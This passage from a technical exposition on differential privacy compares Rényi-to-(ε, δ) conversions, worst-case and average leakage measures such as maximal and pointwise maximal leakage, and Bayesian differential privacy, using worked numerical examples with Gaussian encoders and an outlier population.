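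[ln(1/δ) + λ · D_(λ+1)] / λ

over λ when someone asks for ε. As λ grows, this expression falls to a single minimum and then rises, so a simple bisection search finds the best order.

### Tighter conversions

The proof by Markov's inequality is loose in two places. It replaces the probability that the loss exceeds ε with an upper bound, and it then uses that bound as δ, although the true δ is smaller than the probability itself. At ε = 5.30, the proof guarantees only δ = 10⁻⁵ for the equal-noise encoder, whose loss exceeds ε with probability 8 × 10⁻⁷ and whose true δ is 1.3 × 10⁻⁷.

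Canonne and colleagues start from the exact expression for one pair of inputs,

δ = E[max(0, 1 − e^(ε−L))], with z drawn from P.

They find the smallest multiple of e^((α−1)L) that never falls below the quantity inside the mean. Averaging that multiple brings in the divergence, and solving for ε gives

ε = D_α + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1) + ln(1 − 1/α) − ln(α)/(α − 1).

The two new terms are both negative, so the result is always better than the standard formula. For the equal-noise encoder, it gives ε = 4.73 at an order of about 5.4, which closes more than half the gap between 5.30 and the exact 4.38. At order 1.1, it still gives 112. In *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Renyi Differential Privacy* (2019), Balle and colleagues had already obtained an equivalent formula by treating the observer's guess as a statistical test.

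In *Three Variants of Differential Privacy*, Asoodeh, Liao and colleagues (2020) determined the best guarantee that a Rényi bound at one order can give. They proved that the worst case always occurs for a mechanism with two possible outputs, which reduces the problem to a search over a single probability. For 1,000 or fewer Gaussian releases with σ = 20, their simpler approximation to the optimum lowered ε by up to 0.75 compared with the standard conversion. In training, it allowed about 100 more iterations for the same ε once ε was above 6. Canonne and colleagues implemented the exact optimum and found that it barely improved on their own formula in the range they cared about and was numerically unstable for small δ.

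At order 1.1 the optimum improves on the simpler formula, but it still gives ε ≈ 83 when D_1.1 = 0.55 and δ = 10⁻⁵, which is too large to be useful. No better proof can lower this figure, because some encoder attains it. That encoder adds a distinctive pattern to about one code in 91,000 for x and one in 10⁴² for x', and otherwise treats the two inputs alike. Its divergence at order 1.1 is 0.55, the same as for the equal-noise Gaussian encoder, but a code with the pattern almost certainly came from x. Guaranteeing ε = 5 at this δ from order 1.1 alone would require a divergence of at most about 0.0001.

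### What the full curve can and can't recover

An analyst who has the whole Rényi curve can get a stronger guarantee than by converting at the single best order. Riess, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal conversion from Rényi Differential Privacy to f-Differential Privacy*, consider an observer who tests whether the input was x rather than x'. The test's false-positive rate is the probability of answering x when the input was x', and its power is the probability of answering x when the input was x. A Rényi bound at any order rules out some combinations of false-positive rate and power, because the data-processing inequality extends the bound to the test's yes-or-no answer.

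At a false-positive rate of one in a million, D_1.1 ≤ 0.55 allows a power of up to 3.3%. The equal-noise encoder's bound at order 5.8 lowers this limit to 0.012%, and the encoder's true maximum power is 0.0087%. Riess and colleagues proved that the best conversion keeps only the combinations of false-positive rate and power that every order allows, including orders between ½ and 1, which the usual definition of RDP leaves out. Any tighter result requires information about the mechanism beyond its RDP bounds.

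Such information often exists, and using it can make a large difference. The curve in an RDP guarantee is an upper limit, so mechanisms with different loss distributions can satisfy the same guarantee. For the census data, Terada and colleagues find that the zCDP guarantee alone allows a power of up to 69.8% at a false-positive rate of 1%. When they treat the noise as Gaussian, the power is 48.7%, and a simulation by Kifer and colleagues with the Bureau's actual noise distribution agrees to two decimal places. Terada and colleagues still call the lower figure supplementary, since nobody has proved that it bounds the power for the Bureau's noise.

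### Why the conversion doesn't work in reverse

An (ε, δ) guarantee does not imply any finite Rényi bound. Consider an encoder that releases the text itself once in 100,000 runs and random noise the rest of the time. If a million people each use the encoder once, about ten have their text exposed word for word. The encoder still satisfies (0, 10⁻⁵)-DP, which is nominally a stronger guarantee than the Gaussian encoder's (4.38, 10⁻⁵). But the released text has zero probability under any other input, so the privacy loss in those runs is infinite, and so is the Rényi divergence at every order from 1 upwards.

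Mironov uses this contrast to argue that a single (ε, δ) pair doesn't show how a mechanism fails. Gaussian noise makes larger losses steadily rarer and always leaves the observer some doubt, whereas the other kind of mechanism occasionally reveals the secret with certainty. The usual precaution is to set δ far below 1/n, where n is the number of contributors. This makes it unlikely that anyone will be fully exposed, but doesn't rule it out.

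The tool described in *Solo* (2021), which checks whether programs are differentially private, reflects this asymmetry: it converts RDP to (ε, δ)-DP but not back. Bun and Steinke work around the problem with approximate zCDP, which applies the Rényi bound only after setting aside events with probability up to δ. Every (ε, δ)-DP mechanism satisfies this weaker definition with ρ = ε²/2.

Even a finite ε for every positive δ doesn't guarantee a finite Rényi divergence. The pair of distributions with variances 1 and 0.4 has a finite ε for every such δ, but its order-2 divergence is infinite. Whether the divergence is finite depends on how fast ε grows as δ shrinks. For this pair, ε grows roughly like 1.5 · ln(1/δ), whereas for the equal-noise encoder it grows only like √(2 ln(1/δ)). *Stronger Privacy Amplification by Shuffling for Rényi and Approximate Differential Privacy* (2022) proves a conversion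 back to RDP that requires the slower, square-root growth over a range of δ and a fixed limit on the loss of any single output.

### Current advice on accounting and reporting

When an analyst can compute the full privacy loss distribution, numerical accountants can use it directly, which avoids the conversion loss. Riess and colleagues still call RDP indispensable because it is the only workable tool for some algorithms, for example when tracking each person's privacy loss separately or accounting for the choice of training settings. In those cases, the analyst should keep the RDP curve over many orders, add the curves across releases, and convert the sum once.

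There is less agreement on what to publish. The experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) wanted a report to include ε, δ and other privacy loss measures such as ρ. One called ε "a Rosetta Stone" for the different kinds of differential privacy. The experts also asked for the unit of privacy (whose data, or how much of it, the guarantee protects), the mechanism and the deployment model (local or central DP).

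However, a single ε at a tiny δ can badly understate the protection. For a test against the equal-noise encoder with a 5% false-positive rate, the pair (4.38, 10⁻⁵) allows a power of up to 98.8%, but the true maximum is 26%.

In *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025), Gomez and colleagues recommend reporting μ instead. A mechanism satisfies μ-Gaussian DP if telling two adjacent inputs apart is at least as hard as telling apart two unit-variance Gaussians whose means differ by μ. They found that for many practical algorithms, including DP-SGD, μ carries nearly the same information as the full set of (ε, δ) pairs. *Optimal Conversion from Zero-Concentrated to Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2026) addresses how to convert ρ to μ.

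For an encoder with equal noise, μ is exactly Δ/σ, but some encoders whose variance depends on the input have no valid finite μ. This happens with variances of 1 and 0.4, because the observer's advantage over the Gaussian comparison keeps growing as the false-positive rate falls.

Terada and colleagues propose choosing a false-positive rate and reporting the pure-DP ε that would allow the same test power. At a rate of 5%, this ε is 1.65 for the equal-noise encoder. For the census data, it is 4.25 at 1%, 2.94 at 5% and 3.18 at 10%, far below the published ε of 19.61. These figures hold only at the stated rates and don't mean the mechanism satisfies pure DP. The proposed report therefore includes the range of ε over an interval of rates, whether the guarantee rules out identification with certainty, and the original ρ or μ, so that others can account for further releases.

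The interval needs care when the loss has a heavy tail. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the maximum power is 9.2% for the equal-noise encoder and 10.3% for the one with variances of 1 and 0.4, so the two look almost equally safe. At one in a million, the rate that matters to someone searching for one text among a million candidates, the maximum power is 0.0087% for the first and 0.20% for the second, a 23-fold difference.

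## Maximum, average and population leakage

A Rényi DP guarantee holds for the worst pair of inputs. Much other work on privacy uses mutual information, which averages over a population of inputs. The two figures can differ by a factor of thousands for the same encoder, so "worst case" and "average" are unclear unless the analyst specifies what the maximum or average is taken over.

### Three places to average

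The privacy loss log[q(z|x)/q(z|x')] depends on the code z, the input x that produced it and the alternative input x'. An analyst can average or maximize over each of them separately. The order of a Rényi divergence determines how the loss is summarized over z, from the mean loss at order 1 to the largest loss at order infinity, but not how it is summarized over x or x'.

Suppose a population has 1,000 equally likely inputs. An encoder maps 999 of them to N(0, 1) and the remaining outlier to N(10, 1). Any two ordinary inputs have the same code distribution, so the divergence between them is zero. Between the outlier and any ordinary input, the KL divergence is 10²/2 = 50 and the order-2 divergence is 100.

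The maximum KL divergence over all pairs is therefore 50. If x and x' are random draws from the population, exactly one of them is the outlier with probability 0.2%, so the average is only 0.1. Averaging over only one of the two inputs barely lowers the maximum. When x is random and x' is the worst alternative for each x, the result is still 50, because the outlier is the worst alternative for every ordinary input. When x is the worst input and x' is random, the result is 49.95, because x is the outlier and x' is almost always an ordinary input. A guarantee can combine a worst case over some inputs with an average over others, as Bayesian differential privacy does by drawing the differing record from the data distribution.

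Raising the Rényi order doesn't correct for averaging over inputs. At order 2, the average divergence over random input pairs is 0.2, while the maximum is 100.

An average over inputs also depends on how common each input is. *Information-theoretic metrics for Local Differential Privacy protocols* (2019) therefore lists the worst distribution on the inputs as one meaning of "worst case", along with the worst output and the worst pair of inputs.

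An analyst can also compare x with a single mixture of the alternatives, q(z), instead of comparing it with each x' and averaging the results. This mixture is the distribution of codes from the whole population. The outlier's KL divergence from an ordinary input is 50, but from q(z) it is only 6.9, or log 1,000. The outlier has weight 1/1,000 in the population, so no code is more than 1,000 times as likely under the outlier as under q(z).

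The table sorts six measures by these choices and gives their values in nats for the population of 1,000. A nat is the unit for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.

| Measure | Code z | Input x | Compared with | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum pairwise divergence | Set by the order | Maximum | Worst alternative | 50 at order 1, 100 at order 2 |
| Average pairwise KL | Average | Average | Each alternative, then averaged | 0.1 |
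| Mutual information | Average | Average | All codes, q(z) | 0.008 |
| Bottleneck's KL penalty | Average | Average | Fixed prior, r(z) | 0.05 |
| Maximal leakage | Average | Maximum for each code | All codes, q(z) | 0.69 |
| Pointwise maximal leakage | One code at a time | Maximum for that code | All codes, q(z) | 0.001 or 6.9 |

The outlier has almost no protection, however small the averages are. Whenever the code exceeds 5.69, an observer who knows the encoder and the population can infer that the input was more likely the outlier than not, and only about one in 120,000 of the outlier's codes falls below 5.69. If the code is 10, the probability that it came from any other input is about 2 in 10¹⁹.

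Tests on a sample of inputs can easily miss this. If an analyst picks 100 of the 1,000 inputs at random, the outlier is absent nine times in ten, and both the average and the maximum over the sample are then zero.

### From mutual information to the maximum

Four of these quantities always stand in the same order:

I(Z;X) ≤ average pairwise KL ≤ maximum pairwise KL ≤ maximum pairwise D_α, for α ≥ 1.

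The proof of the first inequality starts from the fact that mutual information is the average over x of KL(q(z|x) ‖ q(z)). For a fixed code, q(z) is the average of q(z|x') over the population. The function −log is convex, so by Jensen's inequality

−log q(z) ≤ average over x' of [−log q(z|x')].

Adding log q(z|x) to both sides and averaging over the codes that x produces gives

KL(q(z|x) ‖ q(z)) ≤ average over x' of KL(q(z|x) ‖ q(z|x')).

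Averaging both sides over x completes the step. The second inequality holds because an average cannot exceed the maximum, and the third holds because D_α does not decrease as the order increases. For the population of 1,000, the chain is 0.008 ≤ 0.1 ≤ 50 ≤ 100.

The gap in the first inequality, between the mutual information and the average pairwise KL, is exactly the average over x' of KL(q(z) ‖ q(z|x')), which is 0.092 here. This gap can be infinite. If two equally likely inputs never produce the same code, the mutual information between input and code is log 2, or 0.69, but the KL divergence between the two code distributions is infinite.

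The proof does not depend on how common each input is, so a worst-case Rényi bound caps the mutual information for every population. A cap on mutual information does not imply a worst-case Rényi bound. In *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2010) showed the same one-way relationship for differential privacy, which implies a bound on mutual information but is not implied by one.

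The reverse direction can fail because of a rare input, such as the outlier, or because of a rare code. The earlier encoder that releases the text itself once in 100,000 runs, and noise otherwise, is a case of the latter. With a million equally likely texts, its mutual information is log(1,000,000)/100,000, or about 0.00014 nats. But every pair of texts has an infinite divergence, and every text has the same chance of full exposure. *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025) cites "name-and-shame" mechanisms as an example of such rare, large disclosures, and notes that a bound on mutual information is compatible with an infinite worst-case leakage. (It uses "privacy loss" for the log-ratio of posterior to prior, whereas most work on differential privacy keeps the term for a pair of inputs.)

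Mutual information can also rank two mechanisms wrongly. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, repeat an example by Geoffrey Smith in which two mechanisms leak information about a random 80-bit key. The first reveals the whole key if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise outputs 1. The second always reveals the first 11 bits. An attacker can recover the key from the first mechanism with probability at least 1/8, but from the second with probability only 2⁻⁶⁹. Yet the mutual information is 10.2 bits for the first and 11 bits for the second, so by this measure the first looks slightly safer.

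One practical reason to use averages, which *Residual-PAC Privacy* points out, is that a bound on mutual information needs less noise when most inputs in the population leak little. In the population of 1,000, noise with a standard deviation of 1 already gives 0.008 nats, while bringing the maximum KL down to 0.5 would require a standard deviation of 10 for everyone. *Information-theoretic metrics for Local Differential Privacy protocols* recommends average-case measures as a supplement to local DP, because an attacker may partly get around the formal guarantee, for instance with side information, and it then helps to know how the protocol affects a typical user.

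### What the bottleneck's penalty bounds

The bottleneck's mean penalty equals I(Z;X) plus KL(q(z) ‖ r(z)), so it is an upper bound on the mutual information. The two terms are the averages of log[q(z|x)/q(z)] and log[q(z)/r(z)], which sum to the penalty's log-ratio. With a standard normal prior, the penalty is zero for the 999 ordinary inputs and 50 for the outlier. The mean is 0.05, of which 0.008 is mutual information and 0.042 is the mismatch between the population's codes and the prior.

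The mean penalty is convenient because training computes it anyway. But if the mean is B, an input of probability p can have a penalty as high as B/p. For the outlier, that limit is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, which is its actual penalty. The limit grows as an input becomes rarer, so without a lower bound on p, the mean does not bound the penalty of any single input.

Limiting the penalty of every input would not solve the problem, because the penalty measures how far an input's encoding is from the prior, not from the encodings of other inputs. Suppose an encoder maps two inputs to Gaussians with means of 0.5 and −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.01. Each has a penalty of only 4.2 against a standard normal prior, but the KL divergence between them is 5,000 because their means are 100 standard deviations apart.

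### Maximal leakage

Issa and colleagues define maximal leakage in terms of an attacker who has one guess at some fact U about the input, where U may involve additional randomness. Seeing the code multiplies the attacker's chance of guessing correctly by some factor, and maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest such factor over all choices of U. If the maximal leakage is ℓ, seeing the code makes a correct guess at most e^ℓ times as likely for any U.

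This definition requires a search over every possible fact, but Issa and colleagues proved that the answer is simply

log ∫ max_x q(z|x) dz.

The upper bound follows from a bound on the joint probability of a value u and a code z. This probability is the sum over x of P(x) · P(u|x) · q(z|x), which is at most P(u) · max_x q(z|x). For each code, the attacker picks the u with the largest joint probability. The attacker's overall probability of success is the integral of that largest value over z, so it is at most max_u P(u) times the integral of max_x q(z|x) over z. The factor max_u P(u) is the chance of success without the code.

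When all inputs are equally likely, an attacker who guesses the input itself attains this bound. When some inputs are more common than others, the proof attaches a random label to each common input, splitting it into pieces about as rare as the rarest input. The attacker then tries to guess both the input and its label. Without the code, the attacker's chance of success is the probability of the rarest input, and seeing the code multiplies that chance by the full integral.

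For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance Δ apart, Xiao and Khisti (2019), in *Maximal Information Leakage based Privacy Preserving Data Disclosure Mechanisms*, derive

maximal leakage = log[2Φ(Δ/(2σ))],

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The larger density changes from one Gaussian to the other at the midpoint, and each contributes an area of Φ(Δ/(2σ)). The formula also applies to the population of 1,000, because 998 further copies of N(0, 1) don't change the maximum. With Δ = 10σ, it gives almost exactly log 2, or 0.69.

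Without the code, an attacker guesses the input correctly once in 1,000 times. With the code, the attacker names the outlier when the code is near 10 and otherwise picks one of the 999 ordinary inputs at random. This doubles the chance of being right, to 0.001 + 0.999/999 = 0.002. Almost all of the improvement comes from the one person with the unusual input, whom the attacker identifies nearly every time.

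Maximal leakage can't exceed log 2 here, about 0.69, however far apart the means are. Moving the outlier's mean from 10 to 20 raises the maximum KL divergence from 50 to 200 but leaves maximal leakage at 0.69. The attacker is already practically certain at a distance of 10, and the pairwise divergence keeps growing because the remaining doubt keeps shrinking.

Maximal leakage depends on which inputs are possible in the population, but not on how common they are. If the outlier were one input in a million, mutual information would fall from 0.008 to 0.000015 nats and the average pairwise KL from 0.1 to 0.0001, but maximal leakage would stay at 0.69. Maximal leakage also reflects the risk from the encoder that sometimes releases the whole text. With a million equally likely texts, the chance of a correct guess rises from one in a million to 11 in a million, so maximal leakage is log 11, or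 2.4 nats.

Issa and colleagues show that maximal leakage is at least the mutual information and that no fixed multiple of mutual information bounds it from above. Their proof uses randomised response on a fair yes-or-no question. If the report is truthful 55% of the time, mutual information is 0.005 nats and maximal leakage is log 1.1, or 0.095 nats. The ratio of maximal leakage to mutual information grows without limit as the probability of a truthful report approaches 50%.

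The same example shows that maximal leakage has no fixed place in the chain of inequalities. The KL divergence between the two answers is 0.020 and their order-2 Rényi divergence is 0.040, both less than the maximal leakage of 0.095. The Rényi divergence exceeds the maximal leakage only from about order 6, and reaches 0.20 at order infinity. For a pair of well-separated Gaussians, however, the KL divergence is 50, which is greater than the maximal leakage of 0.69. Maximal leakage can therefore exceed a bound on the Rényi divergence at a low order.

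A family of measures connects mutual information with maximal leakage. Kurri, Sankar and Kosut (2022), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions*, give the formula for Sibson mutual information of order α:

α/(α − 1) · log ∫ [average over x of q(z|x)^α]^(1/α) dz.

Sibson mutual information tends to ordinary mutual information at order 1 and equals maximal leakage at order infinity. For the population of 1,000, it is 0.008 at order 1, 0.06 at order 2, 0.45 at order 10 and 0.69 at order infinity. The pairwise Rényi divergence of the same encoder at order 2 is 100, compared with 0.06 for the Sibson measure, so a reported order can't be interpreted without the name of the measure.

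Maximal leakage is hard to estimate from samples because they can miss rare inputs. Issa and colleagues prove that the required number of samples grows at least in proportion to 1/θ, where θ is the probability of the rarest input, and that estimation is impossible without a lower bound on θ.

### Leakage from a single code

Maximal leakage takes the worst input for each code but still averages over codes. Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, illustrate what this can conceal with two mechanisms, each with three equally likely inputs and three possible outputs:

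| Input | A: output 1 | A: output 2 | A: output 3 | B: output 1 | B: output 2 | B: output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

Mechanisms A and B both have a maximal leakage of log 2. But mechanism A produces output 3 one time in six, and only input 3 can cause that output, so the observer then knows the input for certain. With mechanism B, the observer is never more than 67% sure of the input.

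Pointwise maximal leakage (PML) tells them apart by assigning a value to each code:

PML(z) = log max_x [ q(z|x) / q(z) ].

Pointwise maximal leakage (PML) is the largest factor, on a log scale, by which seeing a particular code z raises the chance of guessing any fact about the input. It is log 3 for output 3 of mechanism A and log 2 for every output of mechanism B. Maximal leakage measures the same increase averaged over codes, and equals the logarithm of the average of e^PML. In the population of 1,000, codes near zero have a PML of 0.001 and codes near 10 have a PML of 6.9, so the average of e^PML is 0.999 × 1.001 + 0.001 × 1,000 ≈ 2.

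A code's PML cannot exceed log(1/p), where p is the probability of the rarest input, because no posterior probability can exceed 1. PML therefore stays finite for this Gaussian encoder, although the encoder's order-infinity Rényi divergence is infinite. PML depends on the population as well as the encoder, so an analyst who misjudges how rare an input is will get the wrong value.

A limit of ε on every code's PML survives post-processing. If exceptions are allowed with probability δ, the guarantee may not survive, because post-processing can raise the probability of exceeding ε, just as it can raise the probability of a large privacy loss. Saeidian, Pinzón and Palamidessi (2026), in *Information Leakage Envelopes*, describe a mechanism with four equally likely inputs whose output has a PML of log 4, or 1.39, with probability 10% and 0.105 otherwise. Merging each high-PML output with a more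 common one leaves two outputs, both with a PML of 0.18. The largest PML falls, but the probability of exceeding 0.105 rises from 10% to 100%. To account for this, their PML envelope uses the highest probability of exceeding ε that any post-processing can produce. The envelope is hard to compute in general, so they also derive upper and lower bounds.

### Another input or the population

Comparing an input with another input answers a different question from comparing it with the population. By Bayes' rule,

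q(z|x) / q(z) = P(x|z) / P(x),

so mutual information, maximal leakage and PML all measure how far the code moves an observer's beliefs from where they stood before. Kifer and colleagues call this a prior-to-posterior comparison. A pairwise divergence instead measures how different the codes would have been if the person had submitted x' in place of x. It corresponds to what they call a posterior-to-posterior comparison, between an observer's conclusions from the actual release and from a release in which the person's record was replaced.

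In the population of 1,000, the two comparisons differ most for an ordinary input, whose typical code is z = 0. Before seeing this code, the observer was already 99.9% sure that the input was not the outlier, so the code adds almost no information and the PML is 0.001. But the privacy loss against the outlier is 50, because the outlier would almost never produce such a code. For the outlier itself, both comparisons show a severe leak, with a PML of 6.9 and a typical loss of 50.

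Kifer and colleagues object to prior-to-posterior measures because these measures count all learning as a breach of privacy. A large American study that followed volunteers from 1952 to 1972 established that smoking causes cancer. An insurer can use this result to raise the premium of a smoker born in the 1980s. The insurer's beliefs about that smoker's risk have moved far from the prior, although the study can't have contained the smoker's data. Replacing one record in the study would barely change the result, so a posterior-to-posterior comparison doesn't count the insurer's inference as a breach.

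This objection is weak for one code from a known population, because there are no other records to learn anything general from. It matters when an observer collects codes from thousands of users and learns about the population from them, because the observer can then make better guesses even about someone who never released a code.

Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, defend the prior-to-posterior view by using min-entropy, which is −log of the probability of the most likely value, to separate facts about the population from facts about the individual case. A disease rate estimated from a very large sample has low min-entropy, because someone who knows the true population could predict it. One patient's full record has high min-entropy. Saeidian and colleagues prove that if every code has a PML of at most ε under the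 true population, no code reveals with certainty any fact whose min-entropy exceeds ε, because a code can raise the probability of any value by at most a factor of e^ε, which isn't enough to reach 1.

The theorem rules out certainty about a value but still allows near-certainty. At ε = 5, a code can raise the probability of one value to 15% if there are 1,000 equally likely values, and to 99% if there are 150. The theorem also relies on the true population, which designers rarely know. Saeidian and colleagues therefore suggest enforcing the bound for a set of plausible populations.

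The posterior-to-posterior view can miss leakage when records are correlated. *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint* (2016) restates differential privacy as a limit on what the output reveals about one record to someone who already knows all the others. If everyone in a database has the same yes-or-no attribute, this observer already knows it, so the leakage is zero. An observer who doesn't know the other records may learn everyone's attribute, which is nearly one bit about each person. Words in a text are correlated too, so a guarantee for changes to a single word may not stop an observer from inferring that word from the rest of the text.

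The two comparisons meet when the population is allowed to vary. The 2023 paper uses a theorem by Issa and colleagues: the largest PML over all codes and all populations equals the largest order-infinity divergence between any two inputs. To see why, suppose x has probability p and every other input has the same code distribution as x'. For a code with a privacy loss of L in favour of x,

PML = log[ 1 / (p + (1 − p)e^(−L)) ].

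As p approaches zero, the population's distribution of codes approaches that of x', and PML approaches L. At p = 1/1,000, a loss of 50 gives a PML of only 6.9. PML comes close to 50 only when p is far below e^(−50).

The same expression bounds PML under local DP, with ε in place of L and the probability of the rarest input in place of p. At ε = 5, PML is at most 4.86 if the rarest input has probability 1 in 1,000, and at most 0.69 if there are two equally likely inputs. For every population, local DP therefore limits what an observer learns, and the limit is tighter when no input is rare.

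## Bayesian differential privacy and the dispute over typical-case guarantees

A guarantee for every possible input also covers texts that nobody is likely to write. Triastcyn and Faltings proposed Bayesian differential privacy (BDP), which counts each input in proportion to its probability. They developed it for model training, where the mechanism takes a dataset D and releases model weights. The adjacent dataset D' adds one record, x', drawn from a data distribution μ. The idea can be applied to a stochastic encoder by fixing the input x and drawing the alternative x' from μ.

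*Bayesian Adversarial Privacy* (2026) lists four other proposals called Bayesian DP. These require a prior distribution on the data and limit how much the released output can change an observer's posterior beliefs.

### The strong and the weak definition

Triastcyn and Faltings give two definitions. A mechanism satisfies the strong one if

Pr[L ≥ ε] ≤ δ,

where L is the privacy loss and the probability covers both the mechanism's noise and the draw of x'. In ordinary DP only the noise is random. The δ of BDP therefore also allows for rare records, and a record with probability below δ can suffer any loss at all without violating the definition.

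The strong definition limits the probability of a large loss, but post-processing can raise that probability, as it did when an observer discarded one of two randomised responses. Triastcyn and Faltings explain in the 2020 version of their paper that this happens because the definition applies to single outcomes, so a routine that merges several outcomes into one can push the ratio for the merged outcome above e^ε.

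The weak definition instead uses the familiar inequality over sets of outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D') ∈ S] + δ,

with x' again drawn from μ. The strong definition implies it by the same split into small and large losses used to convert a Rényi bound. The weak form survives post-processing for the same reason as ordinary DP, because the inequality already covers every set of outputs. (The 2019 preprint calls the two forms "Bayesian" and "weak Bayesian" DP, while the 2020 version calls them "strong Bayesian" and "Bayesian" DP.)

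The proof averages both sides over x', so the weak form can guarantee very little. Suppose a mechanism releases x' when x' is present and otherwise releases a random draw from μ. Averaged over x', the two outputs have the same distribution, so the inequality holds with ε = 0 and δ = 0 even though the mechanism publishes the record. The strong definition rejects this mechanism because an output other than x' is impossible when x' is present.

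The 2020 version also gives a more useful interpretation in terms of individual records. For each record x', let Δ(x') be the probability that the loss exceeds ε when that record is the differing one. Under strong BDP, the average of Δ over μ is at most δ. By Markov's inequality, the share of records with Δ above a larger value δ' is then at most δ/δ'. With δ = 10⁻¹⁰ and δ' = 10⁻⁵, at least 99.999% of records satisfy the ordinary (ε, 10⁻⁵) inequality individually, and post-processing preserves this guarantee. BDP gives no such guarantee for the remaining records.

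### The Bayesian accountant

To compute ε, Triastcyn and Faltings start from the Markov bound behind the standard conversion, Pr[L ≥ ε] ≤ E[e^(λL)] / e^(λε). In that conversion the two inputs are fixed, and the average equals e^(λD_(λ+1)). BDP averages this over x' as well. The logarithm of the result is the privacy cost,

c(λ) = log E[e^(λD_(λ+1))], with x' drawn from μ.

Setting the bound equal to δ and solving for ε gives

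ε = (c(λ) + ln(1/δ)) / λ.

The analyst then chooses the λ that minimizes ε. Replacing the average over x' with a maximum turns c(λ) into λ times the worst-case divergence, and the formula becomes the standard conversion from Rényi DP. In DP-SGD, the divergence depends on how far one record moves the gradient. The moments accountant uses the full clipping limit as this distance for every record, whereas the Bayesian accountant uses the actual distances, most of which are smaller.

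### What an exponential average does to an outlier

Take the earlier population of 1,000 equally likely inputs, in which an encoder maps 999 inputs to N(0, 1) and the outlier to N(10, 1). Fix an ordinary input x and draw x' from the population. With probability 0.999 the two code distributions are the same. Otherwise D₂ is 100, so at λ = 1

c(1) = log(0.999 + 0.001 · e^100) = 100 − log 1,000 ≈ 93.1.

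An ordinary average of the divergence would be 0.1. The exponential average stays close to the maximum because the outlier's probability of 1/1,000 lowers c(λ) by only log 1,000, or 6.9. If an input has probability p and divergence D, c(λ) is at least λD − log(1/p). The outlier would have to be rarer than about one in 10⁴³ to bring c(1) below 1.

The averaging does help with milder outliers. The table moves the outlier's mean and keeps its probability at 1 in 1,000.

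| Distance in standard deviations | Worst-case D₂ | Bayesian cost c(1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 9 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 25 | 18.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 93.1 |

When λD is below log(1/p), here 6.9, the input is rare enough to offset its divergence, and the privacy loss is close to zero. Above that threshold, the reduction from the worst-case loss is at most 6.9.

At δ = 10⁻⁵ and a distance of ten, the best choice of λ gives ε = 80.3, compared with 98.0 from the worst-case divergence. Neither value offers any protection. If the fixed input x is the outlier, almost every alternative is ten standard deviations away and c(1) is 100, so the person with the unusual text gains nothing from the averaging.

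The definition allows a much smaller ε than its accountant gives. If δ is at least 0.001, the encoder satisfies strong BDP for the ordinary input with any positive ε, because the loss is non-zero only when x' is the outlier. At δ = 0.001, the accountant still gives ε ≈ 58.5. A small Bayesian ε can therefore mean either that all records are fairly well hidden or that an analyst used another method, with a δ large enough to allow for the exposed records.

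### Estimating the cost from a sample

Nobody knows μ exactly, so the accountant has to estimate c(λ) from data. An ordinary sample mean is unsuitable because the bound fails whenever the estimate is too low. Triastcyn and Faltings use an estimate that is too low with probability at most γ, and set γ to 10⁻¹⁵ in their experiments.

They illustrate the method with yes-or-no data. Suppose the true frequency of ones is 1% and a sample contains 100 zeros, so its mean is 0. Their method starts from a flat prior on the frequency and returns the value that the posterior exceeds with probability only 10⁻¹⁵, which is about 0.29. This large overestimate allows for data that the sample lacks.

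For continuous data, they compute e^(λD) for m sampled records, using the larger of the two directions of D for each, and take the mean M and standard deviation S of these values. The estimate is

ĉ(λ) = log[ M + t · S / √(m − 1) ],

where t is the 1 − γ quantile of Student's t-distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. Adding γ to the δ from the Markov bound gives the final δ. This single number now covers unlikely outputs, unlikely records and the chance that the sample misled the estimator.

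The continuous formula is less safe than the estimate in the yes-or-no example. Its proof assumes that the values of e^(λD) follow a Gaussian, the maximum-entropy distribution for their mean and variance. In the population of 1,000, a sample of 100 inputs misses the outlier about 90% of the time, so the estimate fails with about that probability rather than 10⁻¹⁵. When the sample misses the outlier, every sampled value is 1, so M = 1, S = 0 and ĉ = 0 for any γ, while the true value is 93.1. Clipping limits the possible error because no record's divergence can exceed its value at the clipping limit.

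This affects one of the synthetic experiments, where Triastcyn and Faltings drew gradients from a heavy-tailed Weibull distribution and left them unclipped under BDP. The Bayesian accountant matched the moments accountant when the noise equalled the 25th percentile of the gradient norms, and did much better with more noise. But e^(λD) grows exponentially with the squared gradient distance, while the Weibull tail decays more slowly than an exponential. The true expectation of e^(λD), which the accountant estimates, is therefore infinite at every noise level, and the finite curves reflect only the sampled records.

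### The fall in ε from 8 to 0.5

Triastcyn and Faltings's main result is on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. They pre-trained the early layers of a network on other data and trained the last layer with DP-SGD. At 73% test accuracy, their preprint reports ε = 8.0 under DP and 0.51 under BDP, with δ = 10⁻⁵. For an attacker who starts at even odds, the upper bound on the chance of a correct guess falls from 99.97% to 62.5%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, ε falls from 2.18 to 0.62.

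The 2020 version raises the two Bayesian figures to 0.76 and 0.95, at a stricter δ of 10⁻¹⁰. It also corrects the rule for adding up leakage over many training steps. The preprint averaged e^(λD) separately for each step and multiplied the averages, as if every step drew a new differing record, but the same record takes part throughout training. Suppose one record in 1,000 has λD = 1 at each of 100 steps and the others have zero. The preprint's rule gives a total of 0.17, but the correct total is log(0.999 + 0.001 · e^100), or 93.1. For an encoder, 100 codes from an outlier one standard deviation away leak as much as one code from an outlier ten standard deviations away.

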